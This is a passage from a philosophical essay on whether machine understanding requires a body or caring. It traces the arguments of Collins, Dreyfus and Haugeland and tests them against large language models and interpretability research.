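Collins (2020) later conceded more to the view that intelligence depends on the body, in *Interactional Imogen*. He argued that a suitable upbringing is not enough, since cats and dogs grow up in human households and never learn to talk. Madeleine, unlike a computer, had a brain that had evolved in human bodies, which Collins now thought made Lenat's argument less decisive. He left open whether a computer would also need what he called a "generalised body", with senses of up and down, front and back, and movement, but held that those who believed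 so still had to show it.

### Machines without human bodies

Language models come close to an experiment that nobody could perform on a person. Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, repeats an objection from the 2007 exchange that the people in Collins's tests had all grown up with bodies before they picked up the talk in question. Isolating the effect of language would require keeping a child unconscious and without sensation from birth, letting only Collins speak to it, and seeing whether it became a skilled conversationalist. A model trained only on text has never had a body or a sensation, and it does become fluent. The match isn't exact, since the model needs far more words than any child hears and gets them in writing. Even so, it is an example of a disembodied entity becoming fluent in a language, and Selinger had asked how that could happen at all.

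Dreyfus's 2002 prediction was therefore wrong. Language models have no front or back, yet they classify situations enough like people do to converse, translate and give advice. Speech recognition, which he had called a bodily skill, now runs on phones. He seems to have gone wrong by assuming that a network would have to discover for itself which situations people treat as similar. But people with bodies wrote the training text, and what they could reach, what hurt them and what satisfied them affected what they wrote about and how often. A model can learn these patterns from the text without having a body.

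Collins had said much the same about the lion cub, and Guo reads language models as confirming interactional expertise on a large scale. But the models are also awkward for Collins, who had expected fluency to require immersion in social life, because they got it from documents. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) allows that their training is much closer to human socialisation than anything in GOFAI. He thinks it leaves out the earliest stage, in which parents keep calling the same thing by the same name and the child learns that there is a stable world to tell the truth about. In his view, a newborn who could miraculously read but had only the internet to learn from would be no better off. If he is right, a body alone would not make up for what the models lack.

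In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) look for the gap between language models and human experts at the frontier of science. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper seemed to them typical of cranks who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that experts acquire this kind of judgement mostly by talking to each other in closed groups, which language models can't join or at present don't. Some of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's thin record, are in the published literature and available to a model. To learn the rest, a model would need access to conversations, which a microphone might provide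 as well as a body could.

The same paper discusses a version of the Monty Hall puzzle, about a prize behind one of three doors, altered so that the famous answer no longer makes sense. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, and models succeeded a year or so later. Collins and Thorne think this happened because people had meanwhile written about the altered puzzle or engineers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models reasoned better. That may be true of a well-known trick question, but it could not explain a correct answer to a question nobody had answered before.

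A language model is an unusually clear case of a component by Haugeland's test. Its input and output are text, made of symbols from a fixed list, and an operator can move it to another building without changing what it can do. This shows that a system can do a good deal of intellectual work through a narrow interface, but it doesn't refute his account of people, because it isn't evidence about what human nerves carry. His idea that intelligence lies partly in the meaningful world fits the model better, since everything the model learned from is a product of that world. But once trained, the model can answer many questions without drawing on that world again, whereas the ant needs the beach at every step.

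Movement is a harder test than conversation, and Simon was right that machines would converse before they matched human dexterity. Collins always accepted that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it. But a machine may not need a human body to ride one, and in *The New Orthodoxy* he pointed out that engineers had already built a machine that could. He thought the real difficulty was riding in traffic, because its conventions differ between China and America, and no machine then foreseeable could grasp them. Driverless taxis now cope with traffic in several American cities. They need a body of sorts, with wheels and cameras, but their software controls it by sending commands to steer and brake, through the kind of simple interface that Haugeland doubted existed between a mind and its fingers.

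## Could any machine understand, and what would it need?

Haugeland never claimed to know that GOFAI was impossible, but he thought a machine could understand only if it cared about something. By 2006 he was confident that no computer could take responsibility for what it did. In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that a machine would require a detailed model of a human body with human needs, and he thought nobody would ever build one.

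### Why computers don't give a damn

Haugeland's requirement goes back to his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language". He proposed testing whether a machine understands a text by checking whether the text enables it to answer the questions that competent people could answer after reading it. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on the essay, he then described four kinds of holism, each of which prevents a reader from understanding a text by adding up the meanings of its words.

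The holism of intentional interpretation concerns what people believe and want. If a man lies down in the middle of a road, he may be tired, protesting against lorries, or convinced that he is a strip of asphalt. Which explanation is plausible depends on his other beliefs. If he thinks he is in his bedroom, he is probably tired.

Common-sense holism is the relevance problem. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" could grammatically refer to either the coat or the bathtub, and only general knowledge about wet coats tells us that it means the coat.

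Situation holism requires a reader to follow a particular situation as it changes. In one story, Khoja sees the moon shining up at him from a well and tries to pull it out with a hook on a rope. The hook catches on a rock, then breaks loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The reader has to work out that the moon in the well was a reflection, because the story never says so.

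Haugeland thought existential holism went deepest. His example was a friend whose pet rat was following her around campus one day when a dog frightened it. The rat ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator has to see how embarrassing the incident was to choose the right one, and that embarrassment makes sense only to someone whose sense of self matters to them and can be hurt. He said computers "don't give a damn" because they have no such sense of self. He also refused to leave such cases for later research on the grounds that they are literary, because everyday talk may be just as sophisticated.

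By Haugeland's own test, the argument no longer holds. Language models routinely choose between such senses and can explain why a story like this is funny, although nobody set out to give them a self that could be embarrassed. Haugeland's 1985 book gave a later version of the argument, in which he predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared their "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) pointed out that a machine might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and that even a machine that had to simulate them could do so without being involved itself.

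### What Haugeland left open

Apart from that prediction, reviewers found no verdict in the 1985 book. Ogilvie (1986) wrote in *Book Reviews* that Haugeland was neither strongly for nor strongly against AI, and that he thought it rested on some very good ideas that might or might not be correct. McCarthy likewise wrote in *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* that Haugeland "doesn't reach a definite conclusion".

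McCarthy and Haugeland disagreed about what kind of open question GOFAI posed. Haugeland called its central thesis, that thinking is computation, a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. McCarthy noted beside this passage that the thesis was more like an unproved mathematical conjecture. If psychologists found that people think in some other way, that would refute GOFAI for Haugeland but not for McCarthy. Haugeland wasn't interested in an alien kind of intelligence. He suspected that "human chauvinism" was built into the concept of intelligence, and that anyone who dropped it would no longer know what they were talking about.

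In 2006 Haugeland still knew of no argument that GOFAI was impossible in principle, and he rejected the best-known candidate, which came from the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for answering Chinese messages. He would not understand Chinese, however fluent the answers were, and he concluded that a computer running such a program wouldn't either. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that this was right about Searle but irrelevant, because Searle plays only the processor, and nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. Researchers had hoped that the whole system would, including its rules and stored knowledge. Those systems had failed, but for reasons unrelated to Searle's argument.

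In the same interview, however, Haugeland said he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility. He argued that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer must run whatever program has the highest priority. He considered the objection that a person who disobeys out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile".

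That is a conviction, not an argument. Haugeland had just remarked that every physical object follows rules of some kind, as the moon does in its orbit. A person can disobey an order even though their neurons must obey the laws of chemistry. Similarly, a language model can decline a request, and often does, even though the computer running it must carry out every multiplication. Haugeland could reply that a model declines only because its developers trained it to, but he would then have to explain how that training differs from a strict upbringing.

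So he was agnostic about GOFAI in 1981, 1985 and 2006, but not about computers in general. In 1979 and 1985 he named something a computer would need. In 2006 he said that computers could not take responsibility at all, although he allowed that some other kind of machine might.

### From being about something to taking responsibility

Haugeland connected responsibility with intelligence through intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something. A map is about a city because people made it to show that city, so its intentionality is derivative. Derivative intentionality can exist only if something has original intentionality. Philosophers had generally assumed that only minds have the original kind. Haugeland wanted to know what makes it possible.

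He argued in the interview with Pagondiotis that a thought can be about a thing only if it can be wrong about that thing, and that the thing itself must determine whether the thought is right or wrong. In science, his example, a theory rules out some of the results that an experiment could conceivably produce, and skilled experimenters with good equipment may still get one of them. Scientists therefore risk finding results that contradict their theories, a risk that astrologers avoid.

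The risk matters, though, only if someone cares about the conflict. A scientist has to care whether theory and observation agree, and check the equipment or redo the calculation when they don't. Haugeland called this ordinary responsibility. These checks usually resolve the conflict, but sometimes it remains after years of effort, and scientists may then have to give up the theory. Being able to face that possibility is a second, deeper responsibility, which he identified with Heidegger's authenticity. He held that this deeper responsibility is necessary for the kind of original intentionality that, as far as anyone knows, only people have.

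The first half of this argument is persuasive, since a claim that nothing could contradict gives no information about the world. The second half relies heavily on science, but people talked about goats and rivers long before anyone tested a theory. Haugeland thought the point also applied outside science, because skills, equipment and institutions can fail too, as when a badly designed boat sinks. But a boatbuilder could correct the design out of habit or for pay, so Haugeland needs a further argument to show that meaning depends on being willing to give up boatbuilding as one knows it.

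### What Dreyfus thought a machine would need

Dreyfus approached the question through engineering. In 1986, graduate students invited him to speak at MIT's AI laboratory on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. Some researchers there were already giving up internal models of the world, or soon would, and in 2007 Dreyfus examined the results.

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of an internal map. A map goes out of date when something moves, while sensors can detect the change, so Brooks believed he had dealt with the frame problem. Dreyfus called the approach an important advance. But the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn, so they never had to determine what had become relevant. Brooks and Dennett then moved on to Cog, a humanoid robot meant to speak and coordinate its eyes and hands.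 It met none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with some complexity added. His brother compared such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards flying to the moon.

Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented roles that any block could fill, such as a block close enough to kick, instead of tracking each block as an object with properties. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger's account of equipment better than Dreyfus himself had, because a person absorbed in a task responds to a possibility for action and not to an object with a function. But the programmers had fixed in advance everything that could matter in the game, and a rule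 determined each response.

Freeman's brain model seemed more promising because it included learning. Freeman had studied the sense of smell in rabbits. When a hungry rabbit finds food, the connections in its olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that first processes smells) change according to how well the food satisfied it. The next time the rabbit meets that smell, every neuron in the bulb takes part in the response. The pattern of activity depends on what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food being present. Learning a new smell slightly changes the patterns for all the others. Freeman contrasted this with a computer's memory, where adding an item leaves the old ones unchanged. The contrast does not extend to artificial neural networks, because training on a new example adjusts numbers that the network also uses for old ones.

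By 2007, Dreyfus no longer objected to computation as such, and he had no objection to running such a model on a digital computer. The brain's shifts from one pattern to another are discrete, so numbers can represent them, and Freeman had already programmed a version. In an endnote, Dreyfus proposed adding temporal-difference reinforcement learning to the model. In this AI method, a system keeps revising its estimate of the reward it will eventually get.

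That left the question of why anything should matter to the machine. A rabbit finds carrots significant because it gets hungry. For a machine to find things significant as people do, its programmers would have to simulate a humanlike body in detail, including its movements, desires, pleasures and pains, along with the culture that people grow up in. Dreyfus thought such projects "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". This is a forecast about engineering and doesn't rule the machine out in principle. Dreyfus also said that he was setting aside the kind of meaning that exists only for beings who take a stand on their own lives, and discussing the kind that people share with animals. Haugeland's argument about responsibility is entirely about the kind Dreyfus set aside.

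### Two readings of authenticity

Both men wrote about that human kind of meaning when they interpreted authenticity, and Henschen's *Dreyfus and Haugeland on Heidegger and Authenticity* compares their interpretations. In his 1991 commentary, Dreyfus held that people have no nature or identity of their own, only shared roles and practices, and that an authentic person acknowledges this. In 2000 he added that some people understand more than the public practices contain. The intuitive experts in his account of skill can act well even where onlookers see nothing to be done, though they can't explain why they acted as they did. A "cultural master" goes further and changes how a whole generation understands an issue.

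Also in 2000, Haugeland modelled authenticity on Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Kuhn held that scientists usually work within an accepted theory without questioning it, and Haugeland compared this normal science to the inauthentic life that people fall into by default. Authentic people keep what they have inherited for as long as they responsibly can, but are ready to give it up. It would be irresponsible to give up at the first difficulty, because most apparent impossibilities turn out not to be real, but it is also irresponsible to refuse to see one that persists.

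Dreyfus replied that being prepared to drop public standards is not enough, because people who follow them are still lost in what "one" does. Henschen agrees, and points to Heidegger's strange vocabulary as a case of authentic language that breaks with public usage. But Henschen does not accept that mastery must be intuitive. Heidegger's favourite example of authenticity was Newton, who met a crisis in physics by formulating the laws of motion. That took conceptual thought, and a theoretical term does not name a tool that a skilled person could get the feel of. Henschen therefore combines the two readings and holds that an authentic person masters a tradition well enough to change it, sometimes by intuition and sometimes by reflection.

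The dispute explains only part of why Dreyfus stressed coping and Haugeland stressed commitment. Dreyfus was writing about skill by 1972 and Haugeland about giving a damn by 1979, long before they published these interpretations. The interpretations also overlap, since Dreyfus's cultural master must be ready to give up an identity and a whole world. They differ more in what each used authenticity to explain. For Dreyfus, authenticity is the highest stage of a skill that begins with ordinary coping, much of which people share with animals. Haugeland made it a precondition of the distinctively human way of being about things. Dreyfus could therefore count a machine that coped as well as a rabbit as a small step towards human intelligence, but by Haugeland's standard it would still lack the kind of meaning he was asking about.

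### Does understanding depend on caring?

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the 1979 essay to language models and argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. Lemelin's opponents hold "additive" theories, which treat the ability to use language as separate from caring, so a machine could have the first without the second. On a "transformative" theory, caring changes what the ability to use language is, so a machine that doesn't care has a different ability, even if it produces the same sentences.

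This protects Haugeland's claim from the success of language models, but it gives up his test. If a machine can answer every question about the rat and still not understand the story, we can't tell from its answers whether it understands. That is close to Searle's position that a system could work very well and understand nothing. Haugeland had objected to Searle's argument but not to that possibility. Still, he judged GOFAI by whether it worked.

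Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look inside the models instead. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels: concepts, facts about the world, and principles that unify many facts. Their main example of a concept comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers found a pattern of activity that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and that reaches full strength only for that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the pattern affects what the model writes.

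They also offer a different source for the distinction between correct and incorrect that Haugeland's argument depends on. Training selects a model's internal states for their effects, as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. A state can in this way acquire the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and if it becomes active for some other bridge, that is an error whether or not anyone cares about it.

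Haugeland would ask whether the error depends on the bridge itself or only on what people have written. Suppose the city painted the bridge blue and nobody mentioned it. A model trained on text would keep calling it orange, and nothing in its training would show that this was wrong. But someone in Helsinki who had only read about the bridge would make the same mistake and would still be thinking about the bridge. So the example doesn't show that a model's states are about nothing.

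Training can even produce something that resembles a change of theory. A model that seems to be only memorising its training data may, if training continues long enough, suddenly start to solve new cases. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced memorised examples with a rule. Beckmann and Queloz rightly count this as evidence against the view that models only match surface patterns. But it is not what Haugeland meant by responsibility, because the memorised answers still fitted the training data, so there was no failure for the model to correct.

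Part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and gets 76 per cent right because it ignores air resistance. The table understands better if understanding consists of good performance, and the formula does if it consists of having the right internal structure. Neither account mentions caring. Some philosophers also require subjective experience, but that differs from Haugeland's commitment, which shows in what scientists do about a result that doesn't fit, whatever they feel.

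Chen and colleagues also suggest that understanding a person may differ from understanding a programming language. If so, Haugeland could still claim, more narrowly, that someone who has never been embarrassed may miss something about embarrassment, even if they can translate every story about it. For the ability to use concepts and connect facts, the evidence from language models favours the additive view, because training produced that ability without anyone first having to make the models care. Caring may still be necessary for standing behind a claim, which means accepting responsibility for it and doing something about it when it fails.

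Haugeland's wording leaves an opening for machines even here. He required the deeper responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people". Most students who talk about electrons have never faced a crisis in physics, and they rely on physicists to take responsibility for the word. A language model relies on physicists too, but so does a printed textbook, which understands nothing. To class the model with the textbook rather than the student, Haugeland would have to show that the student, but not the model, could one day take over the physicists' responsibility. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), however, draws on Heidegger and Haugeland to argue that people might in time make computers give a damn by making them more responsive to finitude, time and a complex world. If that worked, Haugeland could keep his requirement and give up only his confidence that computers cannot meet it.
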